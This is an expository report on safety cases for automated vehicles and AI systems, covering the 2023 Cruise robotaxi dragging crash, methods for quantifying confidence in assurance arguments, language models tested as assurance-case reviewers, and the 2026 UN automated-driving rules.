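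Koopman shows that the Cruise car also drove poorly, although Cruise's staff blamed the Nissan, without which the crash would not have happened. The Cruise car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone in time. The software also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it only checked whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's path.

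Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided hitting her. The conclusion is convincing if the driver reacts only when she lands in the lane. The car was then 6.55 metres from the point of impact, and even with a quick reaction time of 1.1 seconds, a driver would travel about 9 metres before braking.

The conclusion is weaker for a driver who reacts when the Nissan hits the pedestrian. The Cruise car travelled about 23 metres between that collision and its own. Exponent allows 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver who took 2 seconds would travel about 16 metres before braking and another 4.5 metres while braking, and would stop short of her, but a driver who took 3 seconds would hit her. Exponent also thought some reasonable drivers would not react to the Nissan's collision at all.

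### Why the car moved again

The software's response to a collision depended partly on where the car was hit. The software had lost accurate track of the pedestrian, and it wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Its response to a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position and the car set off again. A left-side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified or tracked them. The car stopped only because her body resisted its motion and made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car. According to Quinn Emanuel, the car might otherwise have driven up to 100 feet.

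Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. The failure resembles that of the robot that meets its specification and still hurts someone. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

A remote assistant connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to have its cars clear the road quickly. In his view, the car should have waited for a person to assess the scene.

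Cruise's response made matters worse. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. In several meetings with regulators that day, Cruise's staff played or tried to play the full video over a faulty internet connection, but they did not mention the dragging to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles or to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel did not find that the staff had intended to deceive anyone. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

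California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company recalled 950 vehicles. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the chief executive resigned and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff.

### What is known about Cruise's safety case

Quinn Emanuel and Exponent both excluded Cruise's safety engineering from their work, so their published reports do not establish what safety case Cruise had, or whether it covered a person trapped under the car. The reports do show that Cruise had a public safety report from 2022, a safety management system and internal documents justifying where a car was allowed to pull over.

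Cruise may never have considered that a person could be trapped. It may have considered this but relied on poor evidence that the car would detect the person, or it may have judged the event too rare to matter. The first possibility calls for a better search for hazards, the second for better tests and the third for a stricter limit on acceptable risk. Without the safety case, other developers cannot tell which correction Cruise needed.

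Such a case needs to claim that pulling over after a collision is safer than staying put. That claim depends on three others: that the car has correctly identified what it hit, that it has located where the person is now, and that its present position is more dangerous than the roadside. All three were false or unsupported in this crash.

An assessor looking for defeating evidence could have asked Cruise to place a dummy under a stationary car and see whether the car tried to move. The test would have been hard, because the car's body blocks the lidar's view of the area close to it. An assessor could also have asked what the car would do if the map was wrong.

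### The post-incident clauses in UL 4600

UL had added requirements on "post-incident behaviors" to its standard in March 2023, more than six months before the crash. According to UL Solutions, they are in clauses 10.6.6 and 10.6.7. They address the car's conduct after a crash separately from how well it avoids crashes. An assessor can use them to ask how the car decides whether to move and what happens if it has misjudged the collision.

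Following these clauses might not have prevented the dragging. A developer could have argued in good faith that a car should leave the traffic lane after a minor side impact, which is often sensible. But the Cruise car's software wrongly treated a person under the wheels as a side impact. The clauses would have helped only if the developer or the assessor had then tested how reliably the software recognised each kind of collision.

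A simpler rule would have been more likely to work. After hitting anything that might be a person, the car would not move until a human had checked. Cruise's software already treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person for this purpose, so the rule would have applied. The rule would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane for several minutes, and the developer would have to show that this is the smaller risk.

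### Whether a better average is enough

After the crash, Cruise kept its fleet running. Its chief executive called the event "extremely rare" and pointed to the company's overall safety record. The crash was Cruise's first to injure a pedestrian in more than five million miles, but that distance is far too short to show much about fatal crashes.

The chief executive was appealing to a criterion called positive risk balance, under which an automated vehicle is safe enough if it causes less harm overall than human drivers. Koopman and Widen think this is too weak to be the only test, partly because a fair human baseline is hard to establish and an average may not show who gets hurt.

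They imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If human drivers kill 100 people in a year, 20 of them pedestrians, the new vehicles would kill 50, 40 of them pedestrians. Overall safety would improve greatly, but people who may never ride in the vehicles would face twice the danger.

Koopman and Widen would therefore treat safety as a set of constraints that a vehicle has to meet together. A better average can be one of them. Others would cover:

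- **Who bears the risk:** developers may not shift harm onto pedestrians, emergency workers or disadvantaged neighbourhoods.
- **Lawful driving:** a car has to stop at stop signs, even if a study finds that rolling through them prevents rear-end collisions. NHTSA has overseen a recall of a system programmed to roll through at up to 5.6 miles an hour.
- **Effects on others:** a car has to get out of the way of a fire engine with its siren on, even if its software sees no risk of a crash.
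- **Repeated failures:** a developer has to deal with a pattern of similar incidents, even if each does little harm.

American regulators already apply something like the last constraint. When NHTSA investigates a defect, it looks for a pattern of harm and historically has not considered whether the vehicle is safer overall than a human driver.

The best argument for the statistical criterion is that delay also kills people. Suppose automated vehicles could replace 10 billion miles of human driving a year and cause 20% fewer deaths. At the 2025 rate, human drivers would kill about 110 people over that distance, and automated vehicles would kill about 88. If a regulator held the vehicles back for two years to satisfy further constraints, about 44 more people would die. Their deaths would matter as much as those in a widely reported robotaxi crash, even though nobody could identify them.

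An average also counts every life equally, and outsiders can check it. Constraints require someone to decide which groups and patterns matter, and companies or officials could use a long list of constraints to block a technology they dislike. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make all the same kinds of mistakes. In San Francisco, a human driver hit the pedestrian first and then left her in the road.

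The strength of this argument depends on the evidence for the average, which no company has before its first launch. Even with good evidence, the two sides would disagree about values. Koopman and Widen accept that some constraints might lower the overall benefit, which could mean more deaths in total but a fairer distribution of risk. Someone who cares only about the total would reject that trade-off.

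Many constraints do not force this choice. Requiring a car to wait for a human after it may have hit a person would probably cause few deaths, if any, so both sides could support it. But nobody would have seen the need for it from fleet averages, because one dragging in five million miles hardly changes a crash rate.

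## How assessors judge whether a case is good enough

Two competent auditors can read the same assurance case and disagree on whether to accept it. The ExamAI workshop on auditing AI discussed this problem, and Adler and Klaes report that objective criteria for accepting a case are hard to find. The Zenzic framework, for instance, describes a review procedure but doesn't specify when a reviewer should accept a case.

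Suppose the company with the hospital shuttles reports no missed pedestrians in 3 million simulated encounters and none in 50,000 encounters recorded on the campus. An auditor who trusts the simulator can conclude with 95% confidence that the shuttle misses at most one pedestrian per million encounters, while an auditor who counts only the recordings can put the limit no lower than about 60 per million. Both have read the case correctly, but they give different weight to simulated encounters.

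Scarce expertise and trade secrets make such disagreements harder to settle, and Adler and Klaes see a fundamental conflict between secrecy and safety. Checklists can be cheaper than an assurance case, but an assurance case can also save money by letting the developer concentrate on work that contributes to safety.

The workshop led to a recommendation for experimental spaces where companies can try the method on real machines. Adler and Klaes want financial support for this work because the organisations that do it may not profit from the results. They also want help for smaller organisations that cannot afford to take part in writing standards.

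### Ways to express confidence

The GSN standard describes a four-step review, which Yu and colleagues summarise. The reviewer first works out what the argument is, then looks for errors of form, such as circular reasoning or unsupported claims. The third step is to check that the terms and context are clear. The last is to look for reasons why the conclusion might not follow, which takes the most knowledge. Reviewers who have to dig the argument out of hundreds of pages may check little more than the presentation.

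A developer can help the reviewer by writing a separate confidence argument. The main argument for a forklift might be that it stops for people because its detector finds them. The confidence argument gives reasons to believe the test results, such as that the pictures represent the warehouse and the labels are accurate. This keeps the main argument short but gives the reviewer a second argument to judge.

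In eliminative argumentation, the author searches for evidence that would defeat the case's claims, and confidence grows as the author removes doubts. Such a search could have exposed hazard H73 on the Nimrod. The reviewer can see which doubts the author considered, but even a long list of answered doubts may be incomplete.

Other methods use numbers. With a Bayesian network, the reviewer assigns probabilities to the evidence and states how the claims depend on one another, and software calculates the probability of the top claim. Belief functions let a reviewer divide an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. This distinguishes between reviewers who would all give 50% if asked for a single probability. A reviewer who has seen no tests of a detector could record 0, 0 and 1, while one who has seen equal amounts of good and bad evidence might record 0.45, 0.45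 and 0.1.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recommend calculating probabilities only after the argument has passed other checks. Their method, Assurance 2.0, has this order:

1. Reviewers look for doubts and challenge the argument with them.
2. The author resolves each doubt, or shows that the remaining risk is negligible.
3. Reviewers check that every claim follows from the claims below it, and that no credible new information would change the verdict.
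4. They estimate how confident they are in each claim and combine the estimates.

Assessors may accept small doubts if there aren't too many of them. For example, a tool that analyses software without running it might leave warnings that people have to judge by eye. Ten such warnings could be acceptable, but a hundred might not be.

Reviewers also separate what a piece of evidence measures from what it implies. A test report may establish that the software passed its tests, but the useful claim is that the software is correct. Reviewers therefore ask how often incorrect software would also pass. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, which uses a Bayesian network, correct software passes 98.5% of the time and incorrect software 33.1%. Passing is then weak evidence of correctness, because it is only about three times as likely for correct software.

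The weakness in Bloomfield and Rushby's example is the procedure that decides whether each test result is right. If the developer may not start testing until the specification is easy to test, the pass rate for incorrect software falls to 13.3%, and correct software becomes about seven times as likely to pass as incorrect software. They made up the input figures, but a reviewer can still use the exercise to see where better evidence would help most.

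### A worked example: ten claims at 95%

Suppose the top claim in a case, that a forklift fleet is safe, is true only if all ten of its sub-claims are true. The sub-claims cover such things as the detector, the brakes and staff training, and the assessor is 95% confident in each. How confident the assessor should be in the top claim depends on whether the sub-claims tend to fail together.

| Relationship between the ten sub-claims | Calculation | Confidence in the top claim |
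|---|---|---|
| All hold or fail together | 0.95 | 95% |
| Independent | 0.95¹⁰ | 60% |
| No two fail together | 1 − (10 × 0.05) | 50% |

The lowest possible result in the last row is 50%. If each of the ten sub-claims is false in five of 100 equally plausible scenarios, and no two are false in the same scenario, then 50 scenarios contain a false sub-claim and 50 do not. Any overlap leaves more scenarios without a false sub-claim.

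An assessor who reports only "60%" has therefore assumed independence, often without evidence. For example, several sub-claims may rest on the same simulator, and an error in it could make them all false.

The single number also doesn't show which sub-claims are weak. If the assessor is 99.9% confident in nine independent sub-claims and 60% confident in the tenth, the result is about 59%, almost the same as before. The company should then work on the tenth sub-claim, whereas in the original example it has to improve all ten.

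How the doubts are related matters less when each doubt is small. To have at least 95% confidence in the top claim however the doubts are related, an assessor needs 99.5% confidence in each sub-claim. Assuming the doubts are independent lowers this requirement only to 99.49%. Few assessors could tell these two levels apart or justify either.

Not all sub-claims combine in this way. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives 95% confidence that software contains no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. But the reviewers are only 90% confident that the methods are different enough, and multiplying by this figure reduces the combined confidence to about 89.5%.

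That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, although adding static analysis is very unlikely to have made the software worse. The multiplication does not account for the possibility that testing is sound even if the two methods overlap. Elsewhere, Bloomfield and Rushby give a cautious rule for overlapping evidence, which is to take the higher of the two values. That would give 95% here. Two assessors using the same method could therefore report different numbers from the same evidence.

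Bloomfield and Rushby take an example from other researchers' safety case for an AI system, which claims that the company will withdraw a dangerous function within a week. The company must detect a new kind of cyber attack (48% confidence), then revise the safety case (81%) and take the system offline (56%). Each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so they can be multiplied to give about 22% confidence in the whole claim, although a reader who saw only the 81% might have thought the case was fairly strong.

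### Twelve techniques put to the test

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or related theories, and one used a weighted average. The inventors usually supported their technique with a single example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced these examples where they could, then altered them to see whether the answers remained plausible. They found counterexamples for nine techniques. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example from which they could not build a fair counterexample.

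With six techniques, good evidence could mask bad or missing evidence. One of them rated the support for the top claim of a test argument covering 21 hazards at 0.80 out of 1. When the researchers cut the score of the evidence about one hazard from 0.80 to 0.05, support for the top claim fell only to 0.77, and the argument still counted as acceptable. When they then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or the quality of the evidence, support dropped to 0.08. Engineers have some freedom in how they divide up hazards, so the same case could pass or fail depending on how finely they divide them.

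Another technique gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when the analyst was 85% sure that the list of hazards was complete. When the researchers reduced the 85% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only to 86.4%, which is implausibly high for an analyst who thinks the list is almost certainly incomplete.

One technique used a questionnaire to rate the log in which engineers record hazards. The questions covered whether a different person had checked the log and whether there was information on the competence of the staff. A log written and checked by two engineers with long records of incompetence could get top marks, because the second question required only that the information exist.

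Only two of the techniques came with tests on people. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged short arguments on a five-point scale. When students judged the same argument twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of argument. The technique's scores differed from the students' by about as much, 0.7 to 1.1 points. Graydon and Holloway called this encouraging, but pointed out that the inventors had used the same data to set up the technique and to test it. Students may also judge differently from professionals, and agreement with people's judgments does not show that a technique is accurate if those judgments are wrong.

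The inventors of the other technique presented it to 21 safety experts and then asked whether it would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen agreed, four of them strongly, and eight were neutral. The experts may have wanted to please the inventors, and they had no data on the technique's accuracy.

Graydon and Holloway concluded that there was "no plausible justification" for relying on any of the techniques to decide whether to deploy a critical system. They accepted that a technique could be useful despite some odd results, but said its inventors would have to show this through experiments or historical studies.

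Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 avoids the counterexamples. If the evidence for one hazard were worthless, reviewers would reject the argument before calculating anything. For the incomplete list of hazards, their method multiplies confidence in the list by the 90% confidence in the rest of the argument. The result is 76.5% if confidence in the list is 85%, and about 0.09% if it is 0.1%.

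Bloomfield and Rushby also defend numbers in general, because people can interpret the same words differently. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American officials had different understandings of "fair chance", which contributed to a serious mistake. But Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that numbers can mislead too. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on risk calculations although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

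Their reply deals with the arithmetic but moves the difficult decision to an earlier step. Reviewers have to agree that each claim is true before they calculate, and the two auditors of the shuttle would disagree about that. The report contains no experiment on whether different reviewers reach the same result with Assurance 2.0.

### What practitioners think, and how long the work takes

In 2025, Diemert, Shortt and Weber published a survey of how practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, participants doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number" and that the methods gave trustworthy results. They also saw the extra effort as a key barrier.

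Diemert and Weber, who co-wrote the survey, then estimated that effort in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) by counting the decisions a user would have to make with three methods. They modelled a case with 357 elements, a size based on six published cases that averaged 370. For the usual situation, they assumed that software would fill in standard settings and the user would have to fully work out one step in five. In the worst case, the user would have to make every decision.

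| Method | Decisions, usual | Hours, usual | Decisions, worst case | Hours, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certus, which uses levels of belief in words | 390 | 13 | 10,141 | 270 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 | 971 | 18 |
| Belief functions | 735 | 26 | 1,716 | 34 |

These hours come from a model, and nobody timed any users. Diemert and Weber relied on intuition to choose five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a reasoning step. The modelled case has 132 items of evidence, so the five-minute assumption accounts for 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. This assumption also explains most of the difference between the methods, because belief functions require two judgements per item and the others require one.

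Five minutes may be enough to check that somebody approved a document, but not to judge a fault tree or a set of training data. If each item took an hour, Certus would take about 134 hours in the usual situation. An assessor has to study the evidence anyway, so using numbers adds only part of this time.

Diemert and Weber also invented Certus, and Diemert works for a company that sells software for managing assurance cases. The study is still a useful answer to Graydon and Holloway, who had found no data on how the techniques would work on a full-sized case. One technique they examined needs at least 51 diagram elements for each item of evidence. It would add more than 5,600 elements to a case with 110 items of evidence, the average for the six published cases.

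### Whether assurance cases improve safety or reviews

There is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. In a 2017 report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 publications, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, and set out the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits of safety cases.

Such a survey can show why engineers value the method. Someone who has written assurance cases for years can say whether the work uncovered a missing assumption. But they have usually not seen the same project done without an assurance case, and people who dislike the method may have moved to other work. The heavy use in the car industry that Adler and Klaes report is also evidence that the industry accepts the method, not that the method reduces accidents.

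In a controlled comparison, researchers could insert 20 known safety faults into the documents for one machine and give those documents to two groups of assessors. One group would also receive an assurance case, and the other the same information in an ordinary report. If the first group found 15 faults on average and the second ten, with similar numbers of false alarms and hours worked, the assurance case would have improved the review. The experiment with 31 students had no such comparison group and did not measure whether anyone found faults.

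Linking the quality of a case to later accidents is even harder, because serious accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential. Graydon and Holloway suggest that researchers collect a historical record and check whether systems with higher assessed confidence had fewer accidents. A simpler first step would be to check whether assessors who apply the same technique to the same argument get similar results. Agreement alone would not show that the technique works, since assessors who rated every argument "medium" would agree perfectly without distinguishing strong arguments from weak ones.

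### Language models as reviewers

Reviewing an assurance case takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have tried using language models for some of the work. In November 2025, Yu and colleagues published an experiment with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model reviewed four published assurance cases for a car's lane-keeping system, the component of Baidu's Apollo driving system that predicts the paths of other road users, a pain medication pump, and the security of a messaging server. The cases had between 24 and 76 elements, far fewer than the average of 370 in Diemert and Weber's sample.

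The models applied the four review steps of the GSN standard one at a time. The researchers tried a plain request, a request with step-by-step instructions, and the same instructions with a worked example. They ran every combination five times and obtained 960 reviews.

There was no agreed list of the faults in each case to compare the reviews with. Two of the researchers rated a sample of reviews and agreed on guidelines. One of them then rated all the reviews on how informative, coherent and useful they were, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The averages over all three qualities were as follows.

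| Model | Plain request | With instructions | With instructions and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

Clear instructions helped every model, but usefulness remained the weakest quality. Even DeepSeek-R1, when given an example, scored only 2.8 to 3.0 for it on three of the four review steps. Reviews that followed the instructions had a special format, so the rater could probably recognise them and may have favoured them for looking thorough.

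Some of the findings were good. In the medication pump case, DeepSeek-R1 found that nothing supported the claim that the designers had dealt with the danger of an overdose, and it suggested test results that could fill the gap. GPT-4.1 found all the duplicate labels in this case.

The same duplicate labels led to an error in Gemini's output. Two different goals were both labelled G3, and the output listed both as lacking evidence, although one had support. All four models sometimes invented facts or missed goals that were clearly marked as undeveloped. They also listed information as missing when it was in accompanying documents that the researchers had been unable to give them.

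The models also graded the assurance cases. Their averages all lay between 2.5 and 3.75, where 1 meant a perfect case, but they agreed poorly on individual cases. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, and found values from −0.16 to 0.15. Kappa can be low when most grades are close together, as they were here, but the result is no reason to expect models to give more uniform verdicts than people.

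The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well do better. The larger problem is that the experiment collected ratings for usefulness, not false negative and false positive rates for faults in an argument. A company that wants to rely on an automated reviewer needs both rates, just as UL 4600 requires both for perception.

*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (July 2026) uses classifiers to check the doubts that a language model has raised about an assurance case. This could save reviewers from reading many irrelevant doubts. A classifier that only sorts listed doubts cannot detect one that the language model never raised, so somebody still has to look for missing doubts. The paper also cites a 2025 comparison that found the output of language models "relatively good" but not sufficient for certifying critical systems without people.

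### AMLAS and SACE: common patterns for the argument

Another way to make verdicts more uniform is to give authors and assessors the same outline. Researchers at the University of York have published two sets of guidance for this purpose. Both divide the work into stages, each with its own activities and documents, and a GSN pattern that the developer fills in.

| | AMLAS, 2021 | SACE, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
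| Full name | Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems | Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments |
| Subject | One machine-learned component | The whole autonomous system in its surroundings |
| Stages | Scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification, deployment | Operating context, hazardous scenarios, safe operating concept, safety requirements, design, hazardous failures, operation outside the context, verification |

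A company can use SACE and AMLAS together. For a driverless forklift, engineers following SACE would ask which situations in the warehouse are dangerous and what the forklift should do in them. They would also have to explain what happens if it leaves the area it was designed for, such as through an open loading door. Their analysis might lead them to require that the detector find crouching workers. Engineers following AMLAS would turn this into requirements for the model and the data, then verify the trained model with data that the developers had not used.

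The pattern makes gaps easier to notice. If the company has no pictures of crouching workers, two auditors who follow AMLAS should both notice this at the data stage. Without a pattern, one might look only at the overall error rate and miss the problem. As with Edge Case's template, though, every case that follows the outline may lack a topic the outline omits.

The patterns do not specify how many pictures are enough or what error rate is acceptable. One auditor might accept 500 pictures of crouching workers and another might ask for 5,000, and both would be following the guidance.

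Adler and Klaes's outline begins with the question of whether the developer needs a learned model at all, while AMLAS starts from the decision to use machine learning. In 2022, a research project was examining whether the two approaches fit together, and whether the outline's main claims could serve as general criteria for assessors. The outline's target failure probability would give auditors a number to compare with the test results. Auditors could still disagree about whether the test data represent the warehouse, and whoever sets the target has to decide how much risk to the workers is acceptable.

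## The United Nations rules of 2026: safety cases in vehicle law

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, and both require manufacturers to write a safety case. Governments use WP.29 to agree common technical rules so that companies can sell the same vehicle in many countries. Before the 2026 rules, most developers had written safety cases by choice or to get access to a test site. Once the rules take effect, an authority can keep a vehicle off the market if its safety case is not good enough.

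### Two texts for two kinds of legal system

WP.29 administers two treaties, and each needed its own text of the rules. Countries that apply the 1958 Agreement mostly use type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle type before sale and the other countries accept its decision. The 1998 Agreement also suits countries with other systems, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

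| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Vehicles | Cars, buses, vans, trucks and light four-wheelers | Passenger and goods vehicles |
| Vote needed | Qualified majority | Consensus of those voting |
| Next step | Six months for objections | Each country starts its own legal process |
| Who decides on a vehicle | A type-approval authority | Whoever national law names |

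GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, reproduces the official record of the vote on the GTR. Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, South Korea, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States voted for it. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The American vote counted only for the GTR, because the United States has not joined the 1958 Agreement.

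The UN rules cover fully driverless vehicles as well as systems that drive themselves for part of a trip and then hand control back to a person in the driving seat. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes the rules more narrowly, as a framework for fully driverless vehicles.

The formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July gives them six months to object to the UN Regulation, so in December 2026 it is still legally a draft. If no more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object, it enters into force at the end of January 2027. For the EU, publication in the Official Journal then completes the process, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in about a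 month, which was wrong for the Regulation.

The GTR entered the treaty's registry on the day of the vote, but it does not bind any manufacturer by itself. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to begin adopting all or part of it. A country that finds it cannot do so must give WP.29 the reason in writing. China told WP.29 in January that its national regulation would follow the draft and add more detailed provisions.

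### What goes into the safety case

Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The same document lists the last changes before the vote, most of which corrected numbering and wording. Comments on the earlier drafts are therefore a good guide to the main requirements, but a manufacturer has to check each clause against the final text.

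The most detailed comments came from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers and suppliers in the United States. It supported adoption of the GTR but objected to many of its clauses. According to its account, the draft asks for three things in a safety case:

- **A description of the system**, including the operational design domain (ODD).
- **A safety concept**, which explains how the design deals with hazards.
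- **The argument itself**, made up of claims, arguments and evidence.

WMG, which co-wrote Zenzic's guidance, proposed explanatory wording under which manufacturers should describe how the conditions in the ODD depend on one another, not just list them. For example, a minibus might be able to drive at 40 miles an hour or in heavy rain, but not both at once. If the manufacturer listed the speed and the rain separately, an assessor could wrongly conclude that the safety case covered the combination.

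The manufacturer also has to show that its scenarios cover the "reasonably foreseeable" situations. The Alliance complains that the draft does not specify how many scenarios are sufficient, which leaves manufacturers with an endless task. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises guidance proposed by the European Commission, under which assessors can consider the surroundings, the skills the vehicle needs, the types of scenario and the rules of the road together. None of the four is enough alone, since a company could test every kind of junction in the city and still never test a left turn across a cycle lane at night. This guidance helps an assessor find gaps, but it does not specify when a manufacturer has tested enough scenarios.

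Some requirements in the draft are absolute. The vehicle "shall not cause collisions" and has to comply with traffic rules. The Alliance calls the first requirement unachievable because sensors can become dirty and people can behave unpredictably. The standards body SAE proposed a milder reading, under which one collision on a test track would not end the application. The manufacturer would have to find the root cause of any collision involving the vehicle during testing and, if the system contributed, show before approval that it had dealt with the problem.

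The Alliance also thinks that the draft confuses the argument that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk with the argument that it complies with the regulation. A vehicle that crosses a solid line to pass a broken-down truck may be driving safely but illegally. It may also be unsafe to pass a crowded school gate at the speed limit, even though this is legal. A manufacturer can avoid confusion by giving each argument its own branch in the safety case.

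### How good a driver the vehicle has to be

The vehicle must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act uses almost the same comparison.

The Alliance objects that nobody has defined this driver in measurable terms. It would rather rely on the absence of unreasonable risk until researchers can measure the human benchmark. That standard has a similar problem, because there is no agreed numerical limit for "unreasonable" risk either.

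The draft guidance lets the manufacturer choose the method but requires it to explain how it understands and applies the comparison. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, no method is assumed to be better than the others. A British proposal of May 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, mentions two kinds of method. The manufacturer can compare the vehicle with a model of a reference driver, or it can describe how a careful driver behaves and show that the vehicle does the same.

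The choice of driver model can decide whether a vehicle meets the standard. Suppose a child steps into the road 30 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 30 miles an hour. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 26 metres. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes equally hard needs about 33 metres. If the automated vehicle needs 31 metres, it hits the child, but it still does better than the second driver. A manufacturer that chose that driver as its model could therefore report that the vehicle met the standard.

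Both models also start at 30 miles an hour. A careful driver who saw parked cars outside a school might already have slowed to 20, and at that speed even the driver with slower reactions stops in about 19 metres. To account for this, a comparison must cover how drivers behave as well as how quickly they react. An assessor should therefore ask why the manufacturer chose its model before considering how well the vehicle performed against it.

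### Audits, simulators and test drivers

The rules also require the manufacturer to have a safety management system (SMS) that covers the vehicle's whole life, and an auditor has to check it. The draft extends the SMS to suppliers by requiring the manufacturer to pass its safety requirements on to them. The Alliance found the draft unclear about what qualifications auditors need, how often they should return and whether one country would accept another's audit.

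The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. The manufacturer has to show that its simulator is credible, and the draft's criteria include the qualifications of the people who run it. The Alliance wants assessors to look at the simulator's results instead of the staff's credentials. Results are better evidence when someone has compared them with a real test. But a company uses a simulator mainly for situations it has not tested in reality, and there the assessor has to rely partly on the skill of the people who built the model.

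For systems that hand control back to a person, the manufacturer must also run tests with people. The draft requires the system to check that the user is awake and correctly seated before handing over. The European Commission's proposed guidance asks for test users who resemble the people expected to use the vehicle, not only engineers. It also encourages manufacturers to show how they calculated the number of participants. If 59 ordinary users all take over in time, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such users would. If only 20 users are tested and all succeed, it can claim with the same confidence that at least about 86% would. The Commission removed the references to user numbers and statistical methods from a related explanation of tests of the fallback response. A manufacturer could therefore present a small test there, as long as it explained its choice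 of scenarios.

### One application for approval

Suppose a company wants to sell a driverless minibus in several European countries after the UN Regulation enters into force. The company applies to the authority in one of them.

The auditors start with the safety management system, asking how the company finds hazards, who can stop a release and how it learns about changes at the firm that supplies its cameras. The company then has to show that its simulator is credible. The minibus stops from 30 miles an hour in 27 metres in the simulator but needs 29 on the track. Many of the simulated tests ended with the minibus 1.5 metres short of a pedestrian, so the real minibus would have hit the pedestrian. The company has to correct the braking model and rerun the tests.

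Next, the company submits the safety case, which a reviewer independent of its authors has examined. The draft did not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants internal reviewers to qualify if they are separate enough from the development team, as UL 4600 allows.

The authority assesses the safety case and can run confirmatory tests to check whether the vehicle behaves as the manufacturer claims. Under the Commission's proposed guidance, the assessor can choose scenarios from the safety claims and test inside the ODD, at its edge or beyond it, using the simulator for some tests. If the ODD excludes heavy rain, the assessor can check what the minibus does when a shower turns into a downpour. This is more informative than another test in sunshine, because the safety case depends on the minibus detecting when it reaches the limits of its ODD.

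If the authority refuses approval, the company has to improve the vehicle or the evidence, or narrow the ODD. The draft gave no deadline for the review and no procedure for appeals, which worries the Alliance. Long reviews could delay vehicles that would save lives.

If the authority grants approval, other countries that apply the Regulation accept it without repeating the assessment. In January, Switzerland asked whether authorities in those countries also needed the skills that the draft requires of assessors. Britain replied that only the authority granting the approval did, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This spares small countries the cost of a specialist team, but they must rely on the judgement of an authority that the manufacturer chose. Since competent assessors can disagree about the same safety case, a manufacturer may be tempted to apply where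 it expects the most lenient review.

### A collision after approval

A year later, one of the minibuses brakes hard for a plastic bag. A cyclist behind runs into it and needs treatment for a broken wrist. The draft requires reports of certain occurrences, including injuries that need medical attention, so the company reports the collision. The vehicle's data recorder helps the company reconstruct what happened.

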